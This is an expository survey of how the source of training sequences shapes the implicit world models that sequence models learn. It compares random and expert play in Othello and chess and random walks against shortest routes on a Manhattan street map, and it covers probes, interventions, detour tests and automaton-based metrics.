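# How the variety of training data shapes the world models that sequence models learn: random play, expert games, random walks and shortest routes

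## What is being compared, and how can one tell whether a model has recovered the world state?

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a sequence from the tokens before it. Large language models do this with pieces of text. In recent years researchers have also trained smaller sequence models on board game moves and turn-by-turn driving directions, because they know exactly what these data describe. A list of chess moves describes how pieces move on a board, and a list of turns describes a car's route through a street map. The training data contain only the moves or the turns. Anything the network still learns about the board or the map is called an implicit world model.

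The quality of that implicit model may depend on where the sequences came from. Games can come from champions or from a program that picks legal moves at random, and routes can come from cars taking the shortest way or from cars wandering. Comparing these sources requires care about what differs between them, and more care about what counts as having recovered the board or the map.

### Moves in, no board

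Othello is the simplest of the three main settings. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then flip. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 60 tiles to play on, so *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one per tile. For chess, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) represents each move by its starting and ending squares, so e2e4 becomes the two tokens e2 and e4. For navigation, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents each Manhattan taxi ride as an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions and an end token.

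Training works the same way in all three. After each partial sequence $s$, the network assigns a probability $m(a \mid s)$ to every token $a$ in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to lower the average of $-\log m(a \mid s)$ for the token that actually came next. The network is never given the rules, and an illegal move is represented in training only as a token that never came next. Because the weights start out random, the network at first has no information even about which tiles are neighbours.

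The world state is the set of facts that determine what can legally happen next and later. In Othello, these are the contents of the 64 tiles and whose turn it is. Chess also requires some information about past moves, because a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it has returned to its home square. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) therefore defines the state as the content of each of the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling rights, any available en passant capture and two move counters. It leaves out the record of earlier positions, which matters only for draws by repetition. In the taxi data, the state pairs the current intersection with the destination, which is needed because the end token is legal only on arrival. The Manhattan map has 4,580 intersections, giving about 21 million such pairs.

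Many histories lead to the same state, and the state alone determines what is legal. But a model has to infer the state from the history, because the data contain nothing else. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that making a legal chess move requires working out whose turn it is, locating all the pieces, choosing one that can move, and moving it legally. In Othello, a disc may no longer be the colour of the player who placed it, because later moves may have flipped it, possibly several times.

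### Who produced the sequences

The behaviour policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the rule or player that generates the training sequences. Under uniform random legal play, a program picks each move with equal probability from the legal ones until the game ends. Walker and Lyons generated random chess games this way. Li and colleagues describe their 20 million "synthetic" Othello training games as legal but otherwise random, produced by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". Neither method involves strategy, but the second, read literally, gives a slightly different distribution, because drawing uniformly from finished games favours moves that leave more ways to continue.

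Curated games come from humans or engines that try to win. Li and colleagues collected about 140,000 championship Othello games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models on human games from two databases and on games in which the engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength.

Vafa and colleagues built three sets of routes over one street map. For shortest routes, they took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest path between them. For noisy shortest routes, they lengthened the streets by random amounts, as traffic might, and recomputed the paths on 50 such maps, so one pair of endpoints can have several sensible routes. For random walks, they chose a starting intersection and a length between 3 and 100 at random, then picked a random street at every intersection.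 The destination at the start of each of these sequences is the place where the walk stopped.

### Coverage, diversity, amount and skill

The data sets differ in at least four properties, and one can change without the others. Summing up these contrasts as varied data against expert data is therefore too simple.

Coverage is how much of the set of possible states and actions appears in the data, and how often. Diversity is how varied the sequences are. A million different walks around the southern tip of Manhattan would be diverse but cover almost none of the map. Random play has a similar limitation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that a fully random policy covers the available actions very well, but only in the states it can reach. Even if chess offered just twenty legal moves a turn, any particular opening of ten moves a side would occur by chance about once in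 10²⁶ games. Positions deep in well-studied openings are common in expert data but practically absent from random data.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, has had to measure coverage and skill separately. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats both as properties of the behaviour policy, the policy that generated the data. It measures exploitation by the return the policy earns and exploration by the spread of situations it enters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) measures coverage by counting the unique state-action pairs in a data set, and quality by scaling each trajectory's return between the worst and the best seen on the same problem. It also notes that a data set can score well on both measures and still hold few examples near the states that a good policy would visit.

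The amount of data is the easiest property to overlook, because in the best-known comparisons it changes along with the behaviour policy. Li and colleagues had more than a hundred times as many synthetic Othello games as championship games. The taxi training sets contain 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million noisy ones and 91 million random walks; in tokens, the random walks outnumber the shortest routes by about 39 to 1. The amounts differ because championship games are scarce and a pair of endpoints usually has only one shortest path. A difference between two models trained on such sets could come from any of the four properties.

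### Legal moves

The most direct test is the legal-move rate. The experimenter gives the model partial games that were not in its training set and checks whether its most probable next token is a legal move. An untrained network provides the baseline. In Othello, Li and colleagues found that its top prediction is illegal 93.29% of the time.

A model's predicted move can be scored on whether it is legal or on whether it matches the move actually played. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a position with a white bishop on f1. They prompt the model with the moves so far followed by the token f1, and the model's next token is the square it chooses for the bishop. Five squares are legal, and the player in the game chose b5. Exact-move accuracy counts only b5 as correct, while legal-move accuracy counts all five. No bishop on f1 can move to g1, so choosing g1 suggests an error about which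 piece is on f1, whereas choosing g2 suggests an error about whether g2 is free. Only legal-move accuracy is suitable for comparing behaviour policies, because no model can predict the exact move in a random game better than by guessing among the legal ones.

The legal-move rate is limited because it averages over the positions in the test set, which usually come from the same behaviour policy as the training set. Balogh and Jelasity define a stricter property, soundness, which requires the model's chosen move to be legal after *every* valid sequence that can continue. A model with a high legal-move rate can still be unsound, because a single counterexample refutes soundness. They set aside completeness, the ability to produce every valid sequence, because no learner can be sure of achieving both properties from samples alone, even for quite simple languages.

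### Probes and interventions

A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the world state from these activations. In Othello, the experimenter runs the network on many partial games, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to label each tile black, white or empty. The experimenter then tests the probe on activations that were not used to train it.

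*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that a probe's score means little without a baseline. Guessing "empty" for every tile is right about half the time. A linear probe on an Othello network with random, untrained weights does better, getting only 27 to 29% of tiles wrong depending on the layer, because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves. The important measure is therefore how much better a probe does on a trained network than on an untrained one. A flexible probe can also score well by learning the task itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising. They call a probe selective if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

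Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information it finds. The experimenter trains the probe after the network is finished, so the probe might read a part of the activations that has no effect on the output. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) address these worries with three conditions. A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as the probe could read it directly from the input, *emergent* if it is not a trivial consequence of the required output, and *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way it predicts. They do not infer a world model from perfect behaviour, because a lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board without containing anything one would call a model of the game.

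Interventions test the causal condition. Li and colleagues pick one tile, say a white one, and write down the board $B'$ on which that tile is black. They then change the activations $x$ in small steps,

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error relative to $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeat the edit at each later layer, because otherwise information from the original board leaks back in. If $B'$ allows $N$ legal moves, they compare the network's top $N$ predictions with those moves and count the wrong inclusions and the omissions. Half of their test boards could never arise in a legal game, so a memorised sequence cannot explain success on them.

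This is stronger evidence than a probe score, but it can also mislead. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) found, across a wide range of intervention methods, that edited activations often fall outside the range that the network produces on real inputs. This is often harmless, but an edit can also produce the expected output through a pathway that the network never normally uses, the case that gives *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) its title.

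### Detours

A detour test changes the sequence rather than the model's activations. Vafa and colleagues let a taxi model generate a route one turn at a time. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replace the model's turn with another legal one. They choose the replacement at random or, in the adversarial version, use the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. They make sure that the destination can still be reached by a route of acceptable length, and they record the share of routes that remain legal all the way to the destination.

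A model that tracks its position should cope with the replacement, which is simply one more turn in its input. A model that relies on a shortcut, a rule that predicts well on familiar sequences without tracking the state, is more likely to fail. The test is less familiar to some models than to others, because random detours make a route look more like a random walk and only some of the models trained on random walks. That unfamiliarity is arguably the point of the test, but it means that a failure has two possible explanations. The map inside the model may be wrong, or the map may be right and the model may lose its place on a long and unfamiliar route. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

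Passing a detour test does not prove that a model has recovered the world state either, because a model can handle unlikely moves and still fail against an opponent that searches for its errors. Balogh and Jelasity treat detours as one adversary among several and add a more aggressive one for chess. Before each of its moves, this adversary looks one step ahead and picks the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply.

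### States as an automaton

The most influential metrics in this debate come from Vafa and colleagues, who treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. Illegal tokens lead to a reject state that the automaton can never leave. The set $L^W(q)$ contains all sequences that are legal starting from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ contains all continuations that the model accepts after the history $s$. A model recovers the world if these two sets are equal for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to it.

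Vafa and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the model's next-token predictions are perfect, that is, when after every history it gives positive probability to every legal token and to no others. But a model can be almost perfect on next-token tests and still have recovered nothing of the world state. They illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4.

In a simplified version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of $n$ rows each until the board is full, ignoring any four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model that gives each column probability 1/7, whatever the earlier moves, contains no information about the board. With $n = 1000$, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%. On all of those boards,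 every prediction is legal. With the usual six rows, the share is $(6/7)^7$, or about 34%. The difference is due only to the height of the board, since the model is the same in both cases.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classical result about automata, suggests a better test. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two distinct states there is at least one continuation, possibly a long one, that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose column 1 has three free places on one board and five on another, with plenty of room elsewhere. Every continuation of up to three moves is legal on both boards, but dropping four discs in column 1 is legal only on the second. The continuations legal from both states form the Myhill-Nerode interior. The boundary consists of continuations that are legal from both states until the last token, which is legal from only one. For one pair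 of boards that Vafa and colleagues illustrate, the shortest boundary sequence has 4 moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the boards. A next-token test checks only one move ahead, so nearly everything it checks is in the interior.

Their metrics use the boundary instead. Take two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$. The true boundary, $\mathrm{MNB}^W$, is the set of minimal sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model's boundary, $\mathrm{MNB}^m$, is the set of minimal sequences that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$.

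- **Compression precision** uses pairs of histories that reach the same state. The true boundary is then empty, and the model scores 1 if its own is empty too and 0 otherwise.
- **Distinction recall** uses histories that reach different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the model also separates: $|\mathrm{MNB}^W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))| \, / \, |\mathrm{MNB}^W|$.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the model's own boundary that reflects a real difference: $|\mathrm{MNB}^m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))| \, / \, |\mathrm{MNB}^m|$.

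A single metric is not enough to tell whether a model has recovered the world state. The uniform Connect-4 model treats all histories alike, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is 0.

No one can check every continuation, so the published scores are based on samples. To test compression on the street map, Vafa and colleagues pick a state, walk backwards from it at random to get two histories of equal length, and draw 30 continuations from the model after one of them. If any token in these continuations has a probability of 0.01 or less after the other history, the pair scores 0. The cut-off is necessary because a trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, but it makes the test sensitive to small differences. A turn with probability 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure to recognise the same corner. Balogh and Jelasity call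 the threshold ad hoc, and prefer their adversaries partly because those need no threshold. Beckmann and colleagues' objection also applies here, since a continuation may fail because the whole ride is hard, even though the model placed both histories at the same corner.

Low distinction scores are ambiguous for a model trained on skilled data in a way that they are not for one trained on random walks. A network could have a perfect map of Manhattan, imitate shortest routes perfectly, and still do badly on both distinction scores. At each corner it would give nearly all its probability to the one turn on the shortest route. Any other legal turn would fall below the threshold, and the metric would treat it like a turn into a wall. Compression is fairer to this network, because a perfect shortest-route driver at a given corner with a given destination does the same thing however it got there.

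A later test from the same group avoids part of this difficulty by changing the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) randomly assign each state a label of 0 or 1, train the model a little further on a few labelled histories, and check which labels it gives to new ones. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model is inclined towards the true states, it should give the same label to histories that share a state (which they call respecting state, the counterpart of compression) and often give different labels to histories that do not (distinguishing state). Because the output is an arbitrary label, a preference for good moves no longer counts directly against the model. However, the test measures what the network readily learns next, which may differ from what it used to predict moves.

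## Why would predicting random legal play require more of the world state than predicting skilled play?

A sequence model is trained only to predict the next token, so training pushes it to track the world state only as far as the next token depends on that state. The extent of that dependence varies with who chose the moves. When a player picks uniformly among the legal moves, the set of legal moves determines the probability of each possible next move. A skilled player's move reflects what that player is trying to do, which is often the same in states with different legal moves.

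### The cost of confusing two states

Suppose a driver comes equally often to two corners. Streets lead north and east from corner A, and north, east and west from corner B. If the driver turns at random, the best prediction gives each street a probability of 1/2 at A and 1/3 at B. The average loss is then ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 3, or about 0.896 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

A model that cannot tell the corners apart must make the same prediction at both, and its best choice is the average: 5/12 for north, 5/12 for east and 1/6 for west. Its loss is then about 1.028 nats per turn, which is 0.13 nats, or roughly 15%, above the lowest loss any model could achieve. If the driver is instead an expert who goes north at both corners, confusing the corners adds no loss, because predicting north is always correct.

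More generally, let the confused states occur with weights $w_i$, and let the behaviour policy play action $a$ in state $i$ with probability $\pi(a \mid i)$. The cost of confusing them is

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_a \pi(a \mid i) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid i)}{\bar\pi(a)}, \qquad \bar\pi(a) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi(a \mid i).$$

This is zero exactly when the policy is the same in all the confused states. The rules of the world affect the formula only through $\pi$.

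Few experts are perfectly consistent. If the driver goes north 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining legal streets, confusing the corners raises the loss by about 0.002 nats, a sixtieth of the increase for the random driver. With unlimited data and training, a model would still learn to separate the corners. In a finite run, it would probably learn to do so late, if at all, because separating them reduces the loss so little.

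The random taxi walks of Vafa and colleagues are a partial exception, because each sequence begins with the place where the walk stopped. Knowing the endpoint makes turns that lead there more likely, so the best prediction is no longer uniform. If anything, this helps the argument, because random turns still reveal which streets exist, and the prediction now also depends on where the car is relative to the destination.

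### Illegal moves and bad moves

Skilled data have a second problem, which more training on the same games would not fix. Balogh and Jelasity point out that next-token training on high-quality games does not let a model distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. A strong chess player never moves a bishop along a rank, which is illegal, and hardly ever puts the queen where a pawn can take it for nothing, which is legal, so both moves are absent or nearly absent from the training games.

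Suppose strong players choose a certain legal move once in 1,000 visits to a position. The chance that it never appears in 500 visits is about 61%, so a move missing from expert games may just be poor. If a random player has ten legal moves in that position, the chance that a particular one is missing after 50 visits is about 0.5%, so a move that random players never make is probably illegal.

This overstates the difficulty, because hardly any chess position past the opening comes up 50 times. Whatever its training data, a model has to apply what it learns from one position to others, and this helps with skilled games too. The same bishop move can lose in one game and win in another, so expert games contain plenty of evidence about how bishops move. The problem remains where a whole class of legal moves is nearly always bad, such as promoting a pawn to a bishop. Similarly, if a street is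 so roundabout that no shortest route uses it, a model can't learn that the street exists from any number of shortest routes.

One remedy is to give the model the missing information directly. Balogh and Jelasity train some of their chess models to predict a uniform distribution over all legal moves in each position, instead of the move the player chose. The games then supply only the positions, and a legal blunder gets the same target probability as any other legal move, while an illegal move gets zero. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) goes further by including rule-breaking sequences, labelled as such, in the training data. They work with planning problems in which each action has preconditions and effects, and generate the sequences by random walks. They note that recognising which sequences break the rules is the same problem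 as predicting which actions can come next. Transformers trained this way yielded models that a standard planning program could use with starting points and goals absent from training. Random legal play supplies the same negative evidence only implicitly, through the absence of moves that would be expected to appear if they were legal.

### Turns that no shortest route contains

Skilled data also leave out many situations in which a model would need the state. A street grid with three rows and three columns of intersections is small enough to show this by counting two-step walks. An intersection with $d$ streets is the midpoint of $d \times d$ such walks, since the car can arrive and leave by any of them. The four corners have two streets each, the four intersections along the sides have three, and the centre has four, which gives 4·4 + 4·9 + 16 = 68 walks. The expert in this example always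 takes a shortest route and does the horizontal part first.

| Two-step walk | Number | Occurs on the expert's routes? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, horizontally | 6 | Yes |
| Straight on, vertically | 6 | Yes |
| Horizontal, then vertical | 16 | Yes |
| Vertical, then horizontal | 16 | No |
| Out and straight back | 24 | No |

The expert's routes contain only 28 of the 68. Longer routes add nothing, because every two-step stretch of them is already among the 28.

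A model can fit these routes exactly with a simple shortcut. It compares the origin with the destination to get, say, two blocks east and two blocks north, then outputs east twice, north twice, and the end token. This rule depends on how many turns have been made, but not on which ones, so it does not track the car. Its training loss is still zero, the same as that of a model with a perfect map.

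A single detour can distinguish the counting rule from a model that tracks the car's position. Suppose the car starts in the south-west corner, bound for the north-east corner, and a detour replaces its second turn, east, with north, which puts it at the centre. The counting rule still outputs two norths. The first takes the car to the middle of the top row, and the second takes it off the map. The model that tracks position would go east and then north.

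The expert's routes don't favour the map over the counting rule, so which of them a network learns depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds. Random walks rule out the counting rule, because after two random turns the car could be in several places, and only the turns it took determine which. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports the corresponding failure with several agents. Models trained only on optimal trajectories broke down in states where the agents had left the optimal policy.

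The always-horizontal expert is an extreme case. If the expert chose at random among equally short routes, the data would also include the 16 vertical-then-horizontal walks, bringing the total to 44 of the 68 possible walks. The counting rule would then no longer fit. The 24 walks that double back would still be missing, because no shortest route doubles back.

### Skilled moves can depend on more of the board

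By the same formula, confusing two boards can also increase the loss more on expert games than on random ones. Suppose two boards have the same two legal moves, and an expert always plays one of them on the first board and the other on the second. Confusing the boards adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on the expert's games, five times the increase in the random driver's case. On random games, it adds nothing to the loss at that move.

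In chess, whether a rook can legally slide along its rank depends mainly on the squares in between and on whether the move would expose its own king, but whether the move is good can depend on almost every piece on the board. A model has to learn some of what makes moves good to predict strong players well, but not to predict a random player's next move. So the loss argument establishes that skilled data require different parts of the state, but not that they require less of it. Skilled data require the parts that good moves depend on, which may or may not include the parts that determine legality.

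The argument seems to hold for shortest routes on a map. A good driver chooses turns based on where the destination is and rarely has reason to test the details of each intersection that determine which turns are legal. Theory alone cannot show whether the argument also holds for chess.

### Legal next moves in place of the board

Predicting random play doesn't require the full world state either. Two different boards with the same legal moves call for the same uniform prediction, so a model can confuse them without predicting the next move any worse. In their 2025 work on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues asked whether sequence models group states in this way.

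They used two worlds. In the first, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions, and cannot step off either end. The training sequences are 100 moves long, with each move drawn uniformly from the legal ones. The second world is Othello, for which they used 20 million training games, as many as in the random set of Li and colleagues. All five kinds of network they trained, including a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), chose legal moves at least 99% of the time in both worlds. They then ran the random-label test, training each model further on 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. For Othello, they drew the examples from different orderings of the same ten opening moves, so that a model could not succeed just by checking which moves had been played.

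The Othello transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer not previously trained on moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict legal moves did not make the network more likely to generalise according to the board state.

Vafa and colleagues then split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal next moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 when the moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line. They also trained models to output the whole board, and the boards the models got wrong often allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones.

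The result fits the loss argument well, but it is confounded because states with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways. On the five-position line, the three middle positions share their legal moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs with different legal moves. A model that separated nearby positions poorly, whatever their legal moves, would also produce a gap. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than other pairs.

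The absolute scores also depend heavily on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's distinguishing score fell to 0.36, and with 500 it rose to 0.85. The network also retained information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to report which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. A cautious reading is that next-move training makes differences in legal moves the easiest for the network to use when learning new tasks, but still preserves much other information about the board.

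### What an optimal predictor has to retain

Predicting several moves ahead requires more information about the board than predicting only the next one. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different legal moves a few turns later, and a model that has lost the difference between the boards by then will predict less accurately. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, formalizes this by assigning two histories to the same *causal state* when they give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long. Shalizi and Crutchfield show in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states form the smallest representation that still allows accurate prediction.

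Causal states depend on the distribution of sequences, and so on the behaviour policy. The three-by-three grid has 9 × 9 = 81 world states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination. If the expert always goes horizontally first, the future depends only on how many blocks remain horizontally and vertically. Each number runs from −2 to 2, so there are 25 causal states. A trip from the south-west corner to the centre starts in the same causal state as a trip from the centre to the north-east corner, because the remaining tokens are identical. A model can therefore predict this expert perfectly without representing where the car is on the map.

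A model that predicts random walks optimally cannot merge any of the 81 states, because any two of them differ in some legal continuation and a random walker eventually takes every legal continuation. This is the strongest form of the argument for random data. In principle, it also resolves the concern about boards with the same legal moves, since a model that treated two such boards as the same could not predict whole games optimally.

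*Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a variant of the theory in which a minimal model, the ε-transducer, predicts one process from another. If the input were moves and the output were their legality, the model would depend only on the rules, not on how the player chooses moves. Next-token training doesn't separate the two, so its optimal solution always mixes the rules with the players' habits.

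Do trained networks approach this optimum? Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested small transformers on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. An observer of such a process usually cannot be certain of the hidden state and has to hold a belief, a probability for each possibility. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

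$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on several processes, one of which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who joins midway has to infer where the process is in its cycle. The observer can hold 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same odds for the next bit. If the transformer retained only the information needed to predict the next bit, its activations should not separate those beliefs. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs and compared distances between pairs. Distances in the network matched distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2$ = 0.95) and distances between next-bit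 predictions poorly ($R^2$ = 0.31), so the transformer had retained distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits.

These distinctions appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers, not in the last layer or any other single layer. That may explain part of the apparent conflict with Vafa and colleagues. The last layer only has to produce the next token, so distinctions that don't affect that token can disappear there. Brief further training that relies mostly on late layers would then pick up information about legal moves before information about the board. No one has tested this explanation on the Othello models.

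Shai and colleagues extend their account to board games, arguing that each board fixes the distribution of future moves, so the belief states are the boards. This is right for random legal play but needs two changes for skilled play. First, boards from which a player would continue identically share one belief state, as on the grid. Second, if the games come from players of varying strength, the earlier moves carry information about who is playing, and an optimal predictor has to retain that as well as the board. Shai and colleagues make a similar point about text by different users. A full set of beliefs over chess or Othello boards would also need far more dimensions than the network has, so any real model has to compress.

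Low loss does not guarantee that a transformer has such a compact state. A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, so it has to store whatever it will need later. A transformer can look back at every earlier token at each step and recompute what it needs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) find that attention, the mechanism for looking back, carries out a partial, parallel version of the belief update.

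*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) compares two transformers trained on the same random taxi walks. One was trained in the usual way, and the other had the added objective of making its next internal state predictable from the current one and the next token. This objective raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and reduced the effective number of dimensions in use from 160 to 53, so the training objective matters as well as the data.

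### When random data leave gaps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, found a subtler limit on what random data can do. By "shortcut" they mean a network that computes the state after $T$ moves in far fewer than $T$ successive layers, not a rule that ignores the state. A shortcut of this kind can be exactly right. For example, a network can combine moves 1 and 2, moves 3 and 4 and so on into single transformations, then combine those in pairs, and reach the final state in about log $T$ rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, and that two layers are enough for a walker on a line with a wall at each end.

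They then trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Unlike the game and taxi models, these networks received the correct state at every step as a training label. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution, but accuracy dropped on other distributions.

The clearest case is parity, in which the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. There are only two states and two symbols, so random bits cover every combination thousands of times. But the transformers Liu and colleagues trained appear to have solved the task by counting the 1s and then checking whether the count was odd or even. When each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only about one in a thousand 100-bit sequences contains more than 65 ones. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from one half,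 and it was worse on counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network trained on the same task remained perfectly accurate.

A model can therefore fail to generalise even when its training data covers all of the world's states and actions. The network may rely on an intermediate quantity outside the world state, such as a count, that random data covers poorly. For example, a taxi model that kept a running total of blocks travelled east could fail on unusually long eastward trips, even if its training walks had crossed every intersection in both directions.

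### Predictions

If the argument is right, models trained on random play and models trained on skilled play should make legal moves at similar rates on sequences like those in their training data. The models trained on skilled play should fall behind when they have to continue after legal moves that the players in their data avoided, as happens with detours.

Random data should also improve distinction more than compression. Treating different states alike raises the loss, but treating two histories that lead to the same state as different does not, as long as the model predicts well after each. Only limited data and capacity push the model to represent those histories as the same state. A model trained on random walks could therefore tell intersections apart well and still fail to recognise one it reached by a new route.

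Adding variety to expert data should help only to the extent that it adds moves experts avoid. Noisy shortest routes add sensible alternatives but few wrong turns, so a model trained on them should be nearly as fragile as one trained on plain shortest routes. Even a few random moves should help more. Training on the full set of legal moves at each point should remove much of the remaining difference in how well models learn the rules, but it cannot add positions that the players never reached. Random play has the same limitation for positions that take skill to reach.

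Random data should help most, compared with skilled play, where the legal moves vary from state to state but good choices depend on little of the state, as on a street map. The advantage should be smaller in chess, and expert games could be better for learning the parts of the board that matter most to strong players. If models trained on equal amounts of expert and random chess were equally hard to push into illegal moves, the most likely explanation would be that expert games already contain enough evidence for a network to work out the rules.

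## What do Othello models learn from random games and from championship games?

The best-known comparison of random and skilled data comes from Othello. Li and colleagues trained two transformers, each with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 512 numbers to represent each move. They trained one on 20 million synthetic games and the other on championship games from two online archives, which held 7,605 and 132,921 games. They set aside a fifth of the championship games for validation, which left about 112,000 for training. The synthetic set was almost 180 times as large.

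On held-out games, the synthetic network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship network's 5.17% of the time. Li and colleagues seem to have tested each network on games from its own source. If so, the loss argument does not explain the gap, because it implies that both networks should do well on games like the ones they trained on.

Memorised games can't explain the synthetic network's accuracy. Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but a network trained on these games still had an error rate of only 0.02%. The four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, and some boards that arise after C5 also arise from other move orders. So the reduced set probably still contained nearly all the local patterns that show which moves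 are legal, such as a line of white discs with a black disc at the far end.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes on both networks and on an untrained one. The table gives the percentage of tiles that a two-layer probe mislabelled after each layer of the network.

| Layer | Synthetic | Championship | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
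| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

The board decoded from the championship network's best layer has about six wrong tiles out of 64, compared with about one for the synthetic network. The two networks' boards are similarly accurate after the first layer, but the synthetic network's keeps improving up to layer 7, while the championship network's stops improving at layer 4 and slowly gets worse. The probe scores fit two explanations. The championship network's later layers may be used mainly for choosing a good move, or 112,000 games may have been too few for it to learn the last steps of working out which discs have flipped.

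Linear probes did much worse, with error rates of at least 20% on both networks. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* credits the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with finding the reason: the network represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that with these labels, a linear probe on a network trained to predict legal moves gets 99.4% of tiles right.

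The synthetic network also uses this board to predict moves. When Li and colleagues edited one tile in the activations, the predicted set of legal moves had an average of 0.12 errors on ordinary positions, compared with 2.68 if the edit had no effect. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The edits worked best when they began after the fourth layer. Earlier layers have not yet formed a reliable board, and edits to only the last layers leave too little computation to update the legal moves.

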